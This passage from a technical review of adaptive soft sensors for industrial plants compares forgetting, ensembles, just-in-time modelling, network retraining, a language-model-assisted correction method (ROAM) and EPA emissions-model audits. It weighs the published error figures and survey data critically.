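The first row exaggerates the harm from drift because much of the gap can come from a small training sample. On the catalyst data, the model that never adapts learned from 50 samples, less than 1 percent of the archive, and no plant would install such a model for a year. The drier's process hardly changed, yet the error of its first-batch model was still about 85 times that of the model that kept all the data.

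Larger first batches help to separate the two causes. On the drier, increasing the first batch from 50 to 200 samples cut the fixed model's error from 768 to 387 millionths. On the catalyst data, the error rose from 0.310 to 0.361 with a larger first batch, so a shortage of samples cannot fully explain the error there.

Comparing the second and third rows gives better evidence of drift, because both models received the same cases and only the weights differed. Forgetting cut the error to a sixth on the catalyst data but more than tripled it on the drier data, where the old cases were still valid and discarding them wasted information. An engineer could run this comparison on any plant's archive before paying for an adaptive method.

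The catalyst model with forgetting did barely better than one fitted to the latest batch alone. The two models are nearly the same because a forgetting factor of 0.5 gives all earlier batches combined a third of the weight of the newest batch.

Part of the catalyst result may not carry over to other plants, because the target is a simulated activity, which Bakirov and colleagues describe as using a reaction-speed formula from the literature. This target probably has much less random error than a laboratory analysis. A short memory loses little accuracy when labels are clean, but with noisy labels the trade-off between noise and lag would favour a longer one. Labels were also plentiful. A batch of 50 covered about three days, during which many plants would have collected three to nine laboratory results.

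The catalyst model was less accurate when it was updated less often. With the same forgetting factor, its error rose from 0.023 to 0.058 when the batches grew from 50 samples (about three days) to 200 (about twelve days).

The models' errors on the drier data are also suspiciously small. Bakirov and colleagues plot the target on an axis from −10 to 10, and the better models miss it by about 0.00001. Laboratory measurements of humidity contain random errors that no model could predict so closely, so one of the inputs may have effectively contained the target value. The ranking of the methods is reasonable for a stable process, but their accuracy is probably a poor guide to how well they would predict humidity in real driers.

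### When recent data are all alike

Forgetting old data works badly when a plant runs steadily, as the theory of persistent excitation implies. Kano and Ogawa warn that a recursive model adapts too much in such periods and then no longer works across a wide enough range of conditions. They add that recursive methods cannot handle abrupt changes and that one abnormal sample can spoil an update.

Funatsu's slides describe a filter against the first of these problems. Before storing a new case i, the software compares it with each stored case j:

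index = |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵃ / similarity of xᵢ and xⱼ

Here a is a constant. The software stores the new case only if its lowest index exceeds a threshold, which means the case differs enough from every case already in the database. A plant that runs at one steady temperature for a week would add only a few cases to the window instead of filling it with near copies.

In the slides, Funatsu applies the filter to a distillation column at Mitsubishi Chemical, where the output was measured every 30 minutes and the moving window held up to 50 cases. Without the filter, a little over a day of steady running would have replaced every case in the window. Funatsu concludes that the filter can improve predictions, but shows this only in plots and gives no error figures for the column.

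The filter delays the model's response to slow drift. If the catalyst has lost only a little activity since the last stored case at the same temperature, the new case looks like a copy and the software discards it. The model therefore follows the drift in steps, each starting only when the accumulated change exceeds the threshold.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the estimates of several models. Changing the models' weights is faster than refitting a model, and if an earlier operating condition returns, one of the models may still describe it. This makes ensembles a natural choice for plants that switch between operating modes.

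Funatsu's group weights each model in an ensemble in proportion to 1/RMSE², where RMSE is the root mean squared error on recent data. If an ensemble has two models with recent errors of 1 and 2, the first gets 80 percent of the weight. The slides describe a test at Mitsui Chemicals on a unit that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas. The ensemble combined support vector models with different settings, which the software updated as data arrived. Its error for ammonia at the outlet was 0.087, compared with 0.119 for a single model of the same kind. For nitrogen oxides, the errors were 1.21 and 1.51, respectively.

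That is an improvement of about a quarter for ammonia and a fifth for nitrogen oxides, but the data all came from November 2012. The training and test sets had 10,000 cases each, apparently at one-minute intervals, so the test covered about a week. That is long enough to show whether the ensemble kept up with changing operation, but hardly long enough to show whether it would adapt to a catalyst that decays over years.

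Bakirov and colleagues used an ensemble that weights each member by its past accuracy in similar conditions. When the labels for a batch arrive, the ensemble can assign each new case to the member that predicted it best and update that member with or without forgetting. It can also recalculate the weights without changing the members, or build a new member from the latest batch and merge members that give similar predictions.

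Most adaptive soft sensors apply the same mechanisms at every step. But Kaneko and Funatsu observe that no adaptive model predicts well in all process states, so Bakirov and colleagues also let the software choose a mechanism for each new batch. The software divides the batch into ten parts, tries each mechanism on nine of them, and tests the result on the tenth. It does this ten times and picks the mechanism with the lowest average error.

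A second step, retrospective correction, repairs bad choices. When the next batch of labels arrives, the software goes back to the model as it was before the last update and finds which mechanism would have given the best estimates for the new batch. It adopts that version and chooses the next update from there. For example, if the software added a new member built from three days of unusual operation and the plant then returned to normal, it can undo the addition.

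| Method | Catalyst | Oxidizer | Drier (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New member for every batch | 0.037 | 0.459 | 98.6 |
| Forgetting and new members for every batch | 0.035 | 0.441 | 40.6 |
| Chosen mechanism, with retrospective correction | 0.018 | 0.415 | 7.0 |
| Best mechanism, chosen with knowledge of the next batch | 0.015 | 0.373 | 3.4 |

The last row is a benchmark that no plant could use. On the catalyst data, the software picked the same mechanism as the benchmark in only 53 of 116 batches, but its error was close to the benchmark's. Several mechanisms must therefore often have performed about equally well.

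Flexible choice gave the lowest usable error on all three data sets at these batch sizes, but its lead was less reliable with larger batches. On catalyst batches of 100, retraining on the latest batch had an error of 0.028, compared with 0.029 for the best flexible method. On batches of 200, the best fixed and flexible methods tied at 0.049.

Even on the catalyst data, the best case for flexible choice, most of the gain came from plain retraining. Training on the latest batch alone instead of all the data cut the error from 0.138 to 0.024. The elaborate method cut it to 0.018, so plain retraining achieved 95 percent of the total improvement. Bakirov and colleagues also found their settings, including the forgetting factors, by experiment for each data set and batch size. If they tested on the same data, the errors are somewhat lower than a plant could expect, because an engineer can't tune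 a model on next month's data.

The oxidizer data show how adaptation can cause errors. Emissions reached extreme values roughly every five batches. The method that applied both forgetting and new members each time often had larger errors just after an extreme, because it had adapted to conditions that had already ended. The flexible method was steadier. Still, the method that always applied both had the lowest error of any fixed method on batches of 30, so the harm after each extreme did not outweigh the benefit elsewhere.

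On the drier, building a new member for every batch gave 11 times the error of the simple model that kept everything. In hindsight, leaving the model unchanged was most often the best response to a new batch from the drier.

### Just-in-time models and the value of old data

Forgetting assumes that recent cases are the most useful. When a condition returns after six months, the useful cases are six months old. FLORA3 solved this by storing old rules, while a just-in-time model stores the cases themselves and postpones all fitting until somebody needs an estimate. Saptoro describes the procedure:

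1. Store every labelled case in a database.
2. When a new set of readings arrives, calculate how similar each stored case is to it.
3. Fit a local model to the M most similar cases.
4. Use the model for this one estimate, then discard it.

Each local model covers only a small region, so a simple formula can follow a curved relation. The method can also respond immediately to an abrupt change if the database contains cases from a similar earlier state. It still fails when the y-values shift but the readings stay the same.

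Similarity is usually measured by the distance between two sets of readings, but sets that are close together can come from plants in different states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure drop equals the feed flow in a clean column and is 1.2 times the flow in a fouled one. The present readings are a flow of 10 and a drop of 12, so the column is fouled.

| Stored case | Flow | Pressure drop | Distance from present readings | Ratio |
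|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean column | 11 | 11 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fouled column | 6 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Selecting stored data by distance retrieves records from the clean column, whereas selecting by the relationship between the readings retrieves records from the fouled one. The fouled-column records are the better guide if fouling also affects the product.

Fujiwara, Kano and Hasebe (2008), in *Correlation-based Just-In-Time Modeling for Softsensor Design*, built their method on this idea, because recursive and ordinary just-in-time models do not always work well when a process changes abruptly. Their score can combine the two statistics that engineers use to monitor inputs:

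J = w·T² + (1 − w)·SPE

The SPE is small if the present readings fit the relationships within a group of stored cases, and T² is small if the readings are close to that group's centre. The software fits its local model to cases with a low J. In effect, it uses the relationships between readings as a proxy for a hidden context such as fouling, which works only if that context affects the readings.

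Saptoro points out that engineers have to set w by trial and error. All six versions of just-in-time modelling in Saptoro's review are also sensitive to outliers. If a thermometer briefly gives a false reading, the software looks up cases that match the false reading and fits a model to them.

Kano and Ogawa describe the longest replay of the correlation-based method, on data from Showa Denko's ethylene plant in Oita, Japan. A fractionator there separates cracked gasoline, and the laboratory measures the concentration of aromatic compounds in the gasoline, usually once a day. The plant's model predictive controller has a limit on this concentration. Because the operators don't know the concentration between analyses, they have to keep the column well away from the limit.

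Eight of the soft sensor's nine inputs came from the fractionator. The ninth was the temperature at the outlet of the cracking furnace four hours earlier, since the material takes about that long to arrive. The database began with ten months of records, and the test covered the following 300 days. A recursive partial least squares model, updated every 24 hours, had a root mean squared error of 1.33 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the correlation-based model. Kano and Ogawa reported an improvement of about 28 percent, but their figures work out to 32 percent.

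If operators set their safety margin at twice the typical error, the better model would let them reduce it from 2.7 points to 1.8. The correlation between the model's estimates and the laboratory values was 0.83, so it explained only about 69 percent of the variation.

Much of the recursive model's error seems to have come from a change in compressor pressure around day 100, which was followed by a steady gap between estimates and laboratory values. A plain bias update removes such a gap within a few samples, but neither Kano and Ogawa nor Bakirov and colleagues include one in their comparisons. The fractionator result therefore favours remembering over one kind of gradual forgetting, but does not show how much of the gain this much simpler correction could have provided.

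### Retraining a neural network at a power station

With neural networks, engineers can also choose whether to retrain the whole network or only part of it. In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) tried this on records from a 660-megawatt coal-fired power station. Their network estimates the drop in flue gas pressure across the air preheater, where hot exhaust warms the incoming air. Its eight inputs are temperatures and oxygen concentrations.

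Ashraf and colleagues trained one network on two five-day batches from January and another on two eight-day batches, then replayed the rest of January and April. A network was due for an update when its daily average error exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row. Both networks reached this point between 7 and 10 April. The researchers then used the batch with the failure and the one before it to update each network in three ways, and tested the updated networks on the rest of April. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

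| Update | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble of updated networks | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

Ashraf and colleagues recommend the ensemble for five-day batches, but the errors they list are lower for retraining the last layer (0.0400, compared with 0.0564 for the ensemble), as are the mean absolute errors. For eight-day batches, retraining all layers worked best according to both the text and the figures. The pattern in the listed errors is plausible, because a small batch may be enough to adjust one layer but not a whole network. However, the data cover only one failure at one power station, which is too little to establish a general rule.

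In both cases, the best update restored roughly the original accuracy. The networks' test errors in January were 0.0381 and 0.0385.

The cause of the failure is unclear. The temperature of the incoming primary air changed more than any other input between January and April, as one would expect. Ashraf and colleagues also infer concept drift from changed correlations between pairs of variables, but correlations among the inputs can change without any change in P(y|x). A network trained only on cold-air data could fail on warm air because it had never learned how the process behaves at those temperatures.

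The sampling interval also changed, from ten minutes in January to eight in April, and Ashraf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to this. A network that uses only simultaneous readings should not be very sensitive to the change, but any comparison of the months still has to account for it, along with the weather and any wear.

The updates may also have removed useful information. Ash deposits in an air preheater raise the pressure drop across it, so a growing gap between the measured and expected drop can indicate fouling. A network retrained on data from a fouled preheater predicts the higher drop, which narrows the gap. The study does not report the preheater's condition.

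Ashraf and colleagues discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it adapts to new data. However, they report the updated network's errors only for the rest of April, not for January's data. If the change was seasonal, January's conditions will return, and the plant would need the updated network's error on that data to decide whether to keep the old network for next winter.

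### A language model that reads the shift log

Operators often know why a plant has changed before the laboratory results show it. They write in the shift log that a new ore has arrived or that someone has replaced a sensor, but an ordinary soft sensor cannot use these notes. ROAM, a method Zong and colleagues published in July 2026, turns the notes into a limited correction. It leaves the soft sensor's parameters unchanged, because changing them could invalidate the plant's earlier checks.

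ROAM describes the current mismatch with five numbers. They stand for an offset in a sensor, a change in its scale, a hidden change in load, a change in the speed of the plant's response, and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and the output. At the start of each operating period, a language model reads the logs and some diagnostic figures. For each of the five numbers, it gives a direction d from −1 to 1, a strength s from 0 to 1 and a confidence c from 0 to 1. It also gives an overall uncertainty u. The initial guess for each number is then

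mean = d·s

variance = V_min + (V_max − V_min)·((1 − c) + u)/2

If the language model predicts a moderate upward offset with fairly high confidence (d = 1, s = 0.6, c = 0.9, u = 0.1), the guess is 0.6 and the variance is a tenth of the way from its minimum to its maximum. If the confidence is zero and u = 1, the variance is at its maximum, so the first real measurements quickly override the guess.

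ROAM does not use the language model again during the period. A Kalman filter updates the five numbers using delayed labels and process readings, and it moves each estimate further when its variance is larger. ROAM then multiplies the resulting correction by factors that shrink it when the evidence is weak or the estimated state is far from the training data. With little evidence, the output is close to that of the original soft sensor.

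The main test used data from a thickener at a plant in Nanjing. A thickener is a tank in which solids settle out of mining waste. The soft sensor was trained only on data from normal operation. "Visible" shifts were large changes in the upstream load, while "hidden" shifts included a failure in dosing a settling agent and a change in the slurry's properties. The table gives mean absolute errors multiplied by 1,000 for one type of neural network.

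| Method | Hidden shifts | Visible shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen soft sensor | 22.96 | 0.67 |
| Retraining the last layer | 22.57 | 0.55 |
| Retraining the whole network | 22.90 | 0.48 |
| ROAM with delayed labels only | 20.46 | 0.66 |
| ROAM without the language model | 18.47 | 0.56 |
| Full ROAM | 18.33 | 0.55 |
| ROAM without its limits on corrections | 5.31 | 0.73 |

Full ROAM cut the error on hidden shifts by a fifth. The language model accounts for 0.14 of the 4.63 points of improvement, or 3 percent, and even the version that used delayed labels and no text did better than either kind of retraining. These results contradict Zong and colleagues' claim that ROAM's lead over retraining came from the text in the logs. Most of the benefit came from using labels and readings to estimate a few well-chosen numbers, which control engineers could do without a language model. Swapping in language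 models from other developers changed the error in each category by at most 5 percent.

The limits on corrections had a far larger effect. Without them, the error was 77 percent lower than the frozen soft sensor's on hidden shifts, but higher on visible shifts. The default settings avoid this fairly small loss but give up most of the possible gain on hidden shifts. Whether that is sensible depends on how often each kind of shift occurs in a plant and how much harm a wrong correction would do there.

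The thickener is real, but Zong and colleagues seem to have planted at least some of the test conditions, given how neat the list is. It includes a delayed pressure signal and a wrongly scaled flow reading. They also show a digital twin of the plant, a simulated copy that could have supplied such cases. Their second data set comes from a simulator of penicillin fermentation. ROAM needs further trials on logs from ordinary shifts, where notes may be vague, late or missing, before anyone can judge how much reading the logs helps.

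### Forecasting the ageing itself

All these methods respond to errors that have already appeared. Another approach is to predict the wear. Earlier work on fouling, coking and catalyst decay relied largely on physical models, while *Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods* applies machine learning to the problem. A forecast of catalyst activity can help a plant schedule its next regeneration. It can also give a soft sensor a value for the hidden context, so that the sensor's estimate changes with the catalyst before the next laboratory result arrives.

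Small errors in the estimate of the present state grow over a long forecast. Suppose the catalyst in the earlier reactor loses activity exponentially, and a laboratory result of 83.5 percent conversion on day 60 implies an activity of 0.90. Activity would then be forecast to reach 0.70 on day 203. If the laboratory had measured 82.8 percent instead, the implied activity would be 0.88 and the date would be day 167, so an analytical error of 0.7 points moves the planned shutdown by 36 days. More measurements reduce this error, but only if the decay continues to follow the same curve. Sulphur in a new cargo, for example, could make any forecast from earlier data too optimistic.

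A forecast also depends on how the operators will run the plant. When testing on stored data, researchers can give the model the temperatures and flows that the plant later had. A planner has to use the intended values instead, and may change them because of the forecast, for example by running the reactor under milder conditions so that it lasts until a convenient shutdown date.

### Replay and the closed loop

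The same problem affects every replay test of a soft sensor meant for control. The stored temperatures and flows are those that operators and controllers set at the time, so they do not respond to the tested model's estimates as they would in service.

Suppose the reactor's archive comes from a period when the operators held the temperature at 623 kelvin while the catalyst's activity dropped to 0.7. In a replay, a full bias update removes the error of 11.1 points after one laboratory result, and every later estimate is right because the temperature never changes. If a controller had been using the estimate, it would have raised the temperature after the first correction, and the swings described earlier would have followed. The table gives the estimate minus the true conversion at each laboratory result, in percentage points.

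| Laboratory result | Error in replay | Error with the estimate in control |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Second | 0 | −6.1 |
| Third | 0 | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 0 | −2.6 |

Both columns use the same formula, catalyst and update rule. The average size of the error over four samples is 2.8 points in the replay and about 6 in control.

A better model can also lead operators to run a plant under conditions that its stored data barely cover. At the Oita fractionator, a better estimate was meant to let operators run closer to the limit on aromatic compounds, but the 300 days of data in the replay were recorded while they kept the column well away from that limit. If they had relied on the new model to reduce the margin, the model would have had to make estimates in a region with few stored cases, where an error would be most likely to push the column past the limit.

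If engineers have a model of the plant's dynamics, they can calculate part of this effect with Zhai and Shardt's index of plant-model mismatch. Otherwise they have to try the adapted model in service. Okada and colleagues say that operators must check an updated model over a long period before relying on it, and that this takes considerable effort in plants with many soft sensors. Zong and colleagues leave longer tests of ROAM in closed-loop production to future work.

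## What engineers report and what running plants record

In 2009, few working plants used the adaptive methods that do well on stored data. That year, a Japanese committee on process systems engineering sent its member companies a questionnaire about process control, and Kano and Ogawa published some of the results. The companies reported 439 soft sensors:

| Type of model | Distillation | Reaction | Polymerization and other | Total |
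|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 256 | 32 | 5 | 293 |
| Partial least squares | 41 | 43 | 9 | 93 |
| Physical model | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Just-in-time model | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Hybrid of physical and statistical | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Other linear regression | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Neural network | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two thirds of them used multiple regression, the method behind the one-line formula at Slovnaft. Kano and Ogawa explain that a linear formula fits well enough because a plant usually runs within a limited range to make the required product. All three neural networks were used in polymerization, which is harder to model with linear regression. Kano and Ogawa describe the correlation-based version of just-in-time modeling as a recent proposal, so the low number of just-in-time models doesn't mean that engineers had tried the method and rejected it.

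### The problems engineers named

When the committee asked about problems with soft sensors, the most common answer, at 29 percent, was that accuracy had fallen because the process had changed. Poor accuracy after a change in operating conditions made up another 7 percent of answers. The first problem is mostly concept drift, while the second may be covariate shift, where new inputs reveal that the model's formula has the wrong form. Kano and Ogawa conclude that maintaining the models is the most important issue for soft sensors.

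These percentages probably come from just 14 engineers, the number of the 19 respondents who used soft sensors. The published figures are almost exactly what 14 answers would produce: four for process change, three for the burden of collecting data, two for the burden of modelling and one for each of five other problems. The 29 percent for process change would then represent four engineers. The ranking also depends on how the answers are grouped. Collecting data, preparing them and building the model together make up 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for the two kinds of change. Drift adds to that work, because engineers have to rebuild outdated models.

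The companies also reported 305 model predictive controllers. The main maintenance problem was passing on engineering skill (44 percent), followed by responding to deteriorating performance (33 percent). Many skilled operators in Japan were close to retirement at the time, and process control engineers were scarce. Building a model for one of these controllers can take two weeks of plant tests, so a company that loses the people who know how to do it may keep an old model in service too long.

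Engineers named low robustness to model error as the leading general problem with predictive controllers, at 26 percent. But Kano and Ogawa call the robustness of these controllers outstanding and say that they can keep a plant stable when the model's parameters are wrong by about 50 percent. Both can be true if an inaccurate model reduces performance long before it makes the plant unstable. At Mitsubishi Chemical, projects centred on predictive control improved energy use and production capacity by an average of 3 to 5 percent. An outdated model could erase much of that gain without causing visible trouble.

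### Why engineers distrusted controllers that tune themselves

Control engineers had methods for automatic adaptation but rarely used them. Of 19 respondents, 17 did not use self-tuning versions of the PID controller, the standard simple feedback controller, and 18 did not use a related method called model reference adaptive control. Kano and Ogawa report that no practical, easy-to-use tool was available and that developing one in-house was troublesome. Engineers and operators also felt a "vague distrust" of self-tuning because they could not see how it worked. Bursting would be a more specific reason for distrust, but Kano and Ogawa do not mention it.

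They also say that self-tuning control performs no better than gain scheduling, which is easier to understand. In gain scheduling, engineers work out controller settings in advance for each operating range, and the controller switches between them. Eleven of 20 respondents used gain scheduling at least sometimes. Answers about predictive controllers followed the same pattern, with 28 percent favouring switching between several linear models to cope with process changes and nonlinearity, and 18 percent favouring adding an adaptive function. Engineers can test a set of fixed models before using them, although the set will not cover a condition that nobody anticipated.

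Fifteen of 19 respondents did not use statistical process control, such as monitoring with T² and SPE, so most of these companies probably had no statistical monitor to warn them when a soft sensor was operating outside its usual conditions.

The survey is 17 years old, covers one country and has about 20 respondents, so its percentages are a poor guide to current practice elsewhere. One company may also dominate the results. Mitsubishi Chemical, where Ogawa had worked for many years, had 169 predictive controllers by 2006, so if it took part, it probably supplied more than half of the 305 controllers in the survey.

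In a later review, *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) use questionnaire results to identify similar problems: changes in the process and its operating conditions, differences between individual pieces of equipment, and the reliability of soft sensors. Equipment differences limit how far engineers can reuse a model, as with the vacuum furnaces at Uddeholms. Kano developed some of the methods meant to solve these problems, so he had a stake in their importance, but the companies' counts of installed models depend less on opinion.

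### Upkeep at Mitsubishi Chemical and elsewhere

Mitsubishi Chemical's plant at Mizushima had to maintain 5,006 PID controllers, more than 500 conventional advanced controls and 56 model predictive controllers. In the early 1990s the company trained 15 engineers, who led the installation of predictive control at 15 production units. Later, the work shifted towards smaller units and maintenance. In *Keeping Advanced Process Control (APC) Performance and Maintenance and Improvement*, company engineers Ooyama, Onodera and colleagues describe daily maintenance of the advanced controllers. They were also looking for quantitative measures that would detect deterioration much faster, and for cheaper ways to build models.

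A controller that operators have switched off is an obvious sign of trouble. At one of the company's large monomer plants, 90 percent of the 190 PID controllers were in automatic mode over 30 days. Kano and Ogawa compare this with an average of 70 percent from two publications of 1993 and 2001. These figures cover ordinary PID controllers, which contain no model of the plant, so they do not measure how often operators switch off model predictive controllers. Drift is also only one possible reason for manual operation. Others include a sticking valve and poor initial settings.

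A controller can perform badly while it is switched on, so the share of controllers in automatic mode would not have revealed how badly those at the monomer plant were performing. Operators there had set the controllers to respond very weakly, so disturbances spread easily and the operators often had to intervene. Engineers retuned 112 of the controllers in 12 days, which cut the fluctuation of the controlled variables by an average of 37 percent.

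Software can help find such controllers, but people still have to check the equipment. At Sumitomo Chemical, a diagnostic program flagged 12 valves as faulty among 118 control loops, and 4 of them turned out to have developed trouble. The other 8 were false alarms, but inspecting 12 valves is much less work than inspecting 118. At Mitsui Chemicals, engineers used a similar tool to assess more than 5,000 loops and retuned over 250 that performed poorly.

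False alarms are more dangerous in a control room. In 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. British safety investigators found that the refinery had too many alarms and had prioritized them poorly. A plant that adds drift detectors could send their alarms to the engineers who maintain the models, so operators do not have to deal with them during an emergency.

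### A soft sensor and an analyser that check each other

Engineers at Showa Denko's plant in Oita used a soft sensor to check the instrument that supplied the sensor's reference measurements. *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring* (Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, 2003) describes how they did this on a pair of columns that purify ethylene. The concentration of ethane, the main impurity, must stay below a limit, but the columns are cheapest to run when it is just below that limit, so an error in either direction costs money.

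The soft sensor is a partial least squares model with 17 process variables. For each variable, it uses the present reading and 19 earlier ones from up to 275 minutes ago, which gives 340 inputs and lets the model allow for the time the columns take to respond. A gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a gas mixture and measures its components, also measures the ethane. It sometimes gives incorrect readings that disturb the operation of the columns. The engineers therefore compare it with the soft sensor, and use T² and SPE to decide whether the soft sensor is itself reliable:

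| Disagreement | T² and SPE | Verdict on the chromatograph |
|---|---|---|
| Small | normal | working |
| Small | abnormal | probably working, but unclear |
| Large | normal | faulty |
| Large | abnormal | working; do not trust the soft sensor |

The third row assumes that the relation between the inputs and the ethane concentration has not drifted. If it had drifted while the inputs stayed in their normal range, the soft sensor would be wrong, but the rule would attribute the error to the chromatograph. Chen and colleagues' method, given nearly the same evidence, would treat the reference measurements as correct and update the model instead. The better rule for a plant depends on whether its analyser fails more often than its process drifts. Engineers can settle a particular case by testing the chromatograph on a gas of known composition.

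The rule in the fourth row worked as intended once. During about 100 hours in the May and June 2002 record, a problem in the plant led operators to change the operating conditions considerably. The soft sensor's error became large, and both T² and SPE went far above their limits, so operators following the rules would have ignored the estimate. At almost all other times, the relative error was below 10 percent.

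The record is also evidence of how long a model can last. Kamohara and colleagues fitted the model to data from December 2001 to February 2002, and its errors were still small in August. By then a better control system had moved the columns closer to their economic optimum and T² had risen. The relation the model had learned apparently still held, so an engineer who retrained whenever T² rose would have replaced a good model. However, six months is short compared with the life of a plant, and a distillation column has no catalyst whose decay could change the relation.

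### When a model replaces a stack analyser

Some models must pass legally prescribed tests. A power station or factory that must monitor its exhaust normally installs an analyser in the stack. In some cases, US regulators allow a predictive emissions monitoring system instead, which calculates the concentration of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides from temperatures, flows and other process readings. These models are soft sensors, and engineers have developed them for gas turbines since 1973, according to *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (2023).

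The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets out the tests in a document that took effect in 2009. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) is a later version of it. The owner of the plant has to compare the model with a reference method, an approved way of measuring the exhaust directly. If the model will show continual compliance with an emission limit, the schedule is:

| Check | Frequency | Minimum measurements |
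|---|---|---|
| Certification | at the start, and after a failed audit or major change | 27 runs, 9 each at low, medium and high load |
| Sensor check | daily | none of the exhaust; looks for faulty input sensors |
| Short audit | each quarter without a yearly audit | 3 half-hour measurements, often with a portable analyser |
| Yearly audit | once a year | 9 runs at normal load |

A model that only reports when emissions exceed a threshold needs 9 runs for certification instead of 27. In the certification and the yearly audit, the main score is relative accuracy:

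RA = (|d| + c)/M

c = t·S/√n

Here d is the average difference between the model and the reference method, S is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs and M is the average reference value. The factor t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs. Adding c makes the test stricter for a model whose errors vary widely, because nine runs then give a less certain estimate of its average error.

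For example, suppose the true concentration averages 120 parts per million (ppm) and the model reads 5 ppm too low on average. If S is 6 ppm, then c is 4.6 ppm and RA is 8.0 percent, which is within the 10 percent limit at this concentration, so the model passes. If S is 10 ppm, then c is 7.7 ppm and RA is 10.6 percent, so the model fails.

The limit rises to 20 percent between 10 and 100 ppm, and below 10 ppm the average difference must not exceed 2 ppm. A model that predicts 2 ppm when the true value is 4 ppm would therefore pass, although it misses half of the pollutant.

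A model used for continual compliance also has to pass three statistical tests at certification. The first compares d with c. If d is larger, the owner must multiply later estimates by a correction factor, much like a bias update. The first model in the example would need this correction, since 5 is larger than 4.6. The second, an F-test, checks whether the model's readings vary by about as much as the reference readings. The third requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between the two sets of readings, but EPA waives it if the process cannot be varied enough to change the concentration. Data from such a process lack information in the same way as data from a process under good control.

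### What the emission rules do about drift

EPA deals with covariate shift mainly by rejecting extrapolation. The owner must define a minimum and maximum for every input, and estimates made outside these ranges do not count as valid data. The owner must also test the effect of each fuel, unless the model's training covered it, and evaluate seasonal effects or show that they are negligible. Each input range applies to only one input, however, so the owner needs the daily sensor check to detect when neighbouring thermometers disagree.

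EPA relies on the audits to detect concept drift. If a model fails an audit, or if something happens that could significantly change emissions, the owner must recertify the model within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first. EPA's examples of such events include process modifications, new operating modes and turbine ageing. The owner must also carry out a new nine-run audit after replacing an important sensor if the new one reads differently, which covers models that engineers have fitted to a faulty thermometer.

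The audits can still take a long time to find slow drift. Suppose a model is exactly right when certified and its error then grows by 1 percent of the true value each month. It would pass the quarterly audits at 3, 6 and 9 percent and fail the yearly audit at 12 percent, after two months above the limit. A quarterly audit is also a weak test because it requires only that the average of three measurements be within the limit, without adding c. If the errors are normally distributed, the second model in the example above, which fails the nine-run test, would pass a quarterly audit about 89 percent of the time.

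If a model passes every quarterly audit in the first year and the next yearly audit, the owner can test it less often, replacing the following quarterly audits with one in the middle of the year until the model fails. This saves money at remote sites, but a good record does not guarantee that the turbine will behave the same way next year.

The schedule suits a model that stays fixed between audits. The owner has to finish training the model before certification begins, and may retrain it after a yearly audit if it then passes the F-test and correlation test. A moving-window model that refits itself every day would no longer be the tested model by the following week. It also needs frequent labels, while a plant on the full schedule may measure its exhaust only 18 times a year after certification.

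CEN, the European standards body, has a separate specification for these systems, *Stationary source emissions* (2018). Slovakia issued it as a preliminary national standard in November 2025.

### How often emission models pass

When EPA proposed the US rules, several commenters asked it to drop the quarterly audits. One argued that predictive systems were inherently reliable. EPA kept the audits and replied in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) that neither it nor the commenters had any data showing that such systems stay accurate over long periods without checks.

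EPA also had data supporting the models. Commenters objected to the 10 percent limit because the limit for ordinary stack analysers was 20 percent. EPA answered that the older limit reflected the analysers of the 1970s, and that an "overwhelming majority" of the installed predictive systems it had examined could meet 10 percent repeatedly. It did not state a failure rate in the rule. Its sample consisted of systems already in use, so it may have missed models that had failed early or were never submitted for approval.

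A longer independent test was less favourable. *Long-term Evaluation of Machine Learning Based Methods for Air Emission Monitoring* (Si, Wiens and Du, 2025) followed six models of nitrogen oxide emissions for 28 months. *Data-driven approach for emission monitoring and management* (Si, 2023) lists the methods as three kinds of linear regression, adaptive boosting, gradient boosting and a neural network. Boosting combines many simple models, each trained with emphasis on the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the root mean squared errors in kilograms per hour.

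| Model | Training | 28 months in use |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive boosting | not stated | 0.48 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The two most complex models had the lowest training errors and the highest errors in use. Their errors more than doubled, but drift cannot account for all of the increase. A complex model can fit random noise in its training data, which makes its training error misleadingly low even without drift. Si and colleagues blame this overfitting, along with drifting input sensors and operation outside the ranges common in training. Measuring the error on held-out data from the training period would have helped separate overfitting from drift.

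Si and colleagues contradict themselves about the audits, reporting both that the adaptive boosting model passed two of three relative accuracy audits and that all six models failed all three. Perhaps the model met the accuracy limit twice but failed the accompanying statistical tests, some of which Si and colleagues consider unsuitable for machine learning. Either way, no model passed all three audits. Six models are too few to establish a general failure rate, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a model with a low training error will stay accurate for two years.

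Models based on physical principles may last longer. *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* cites one analytical system that remained accurate over two years of monitoring, though its developers noted that full upkeep requires training. Some other analytical models include turbine ageing in their equations, which turns part of the hidden context into an input, at least for the kinds of wear the equations describe.

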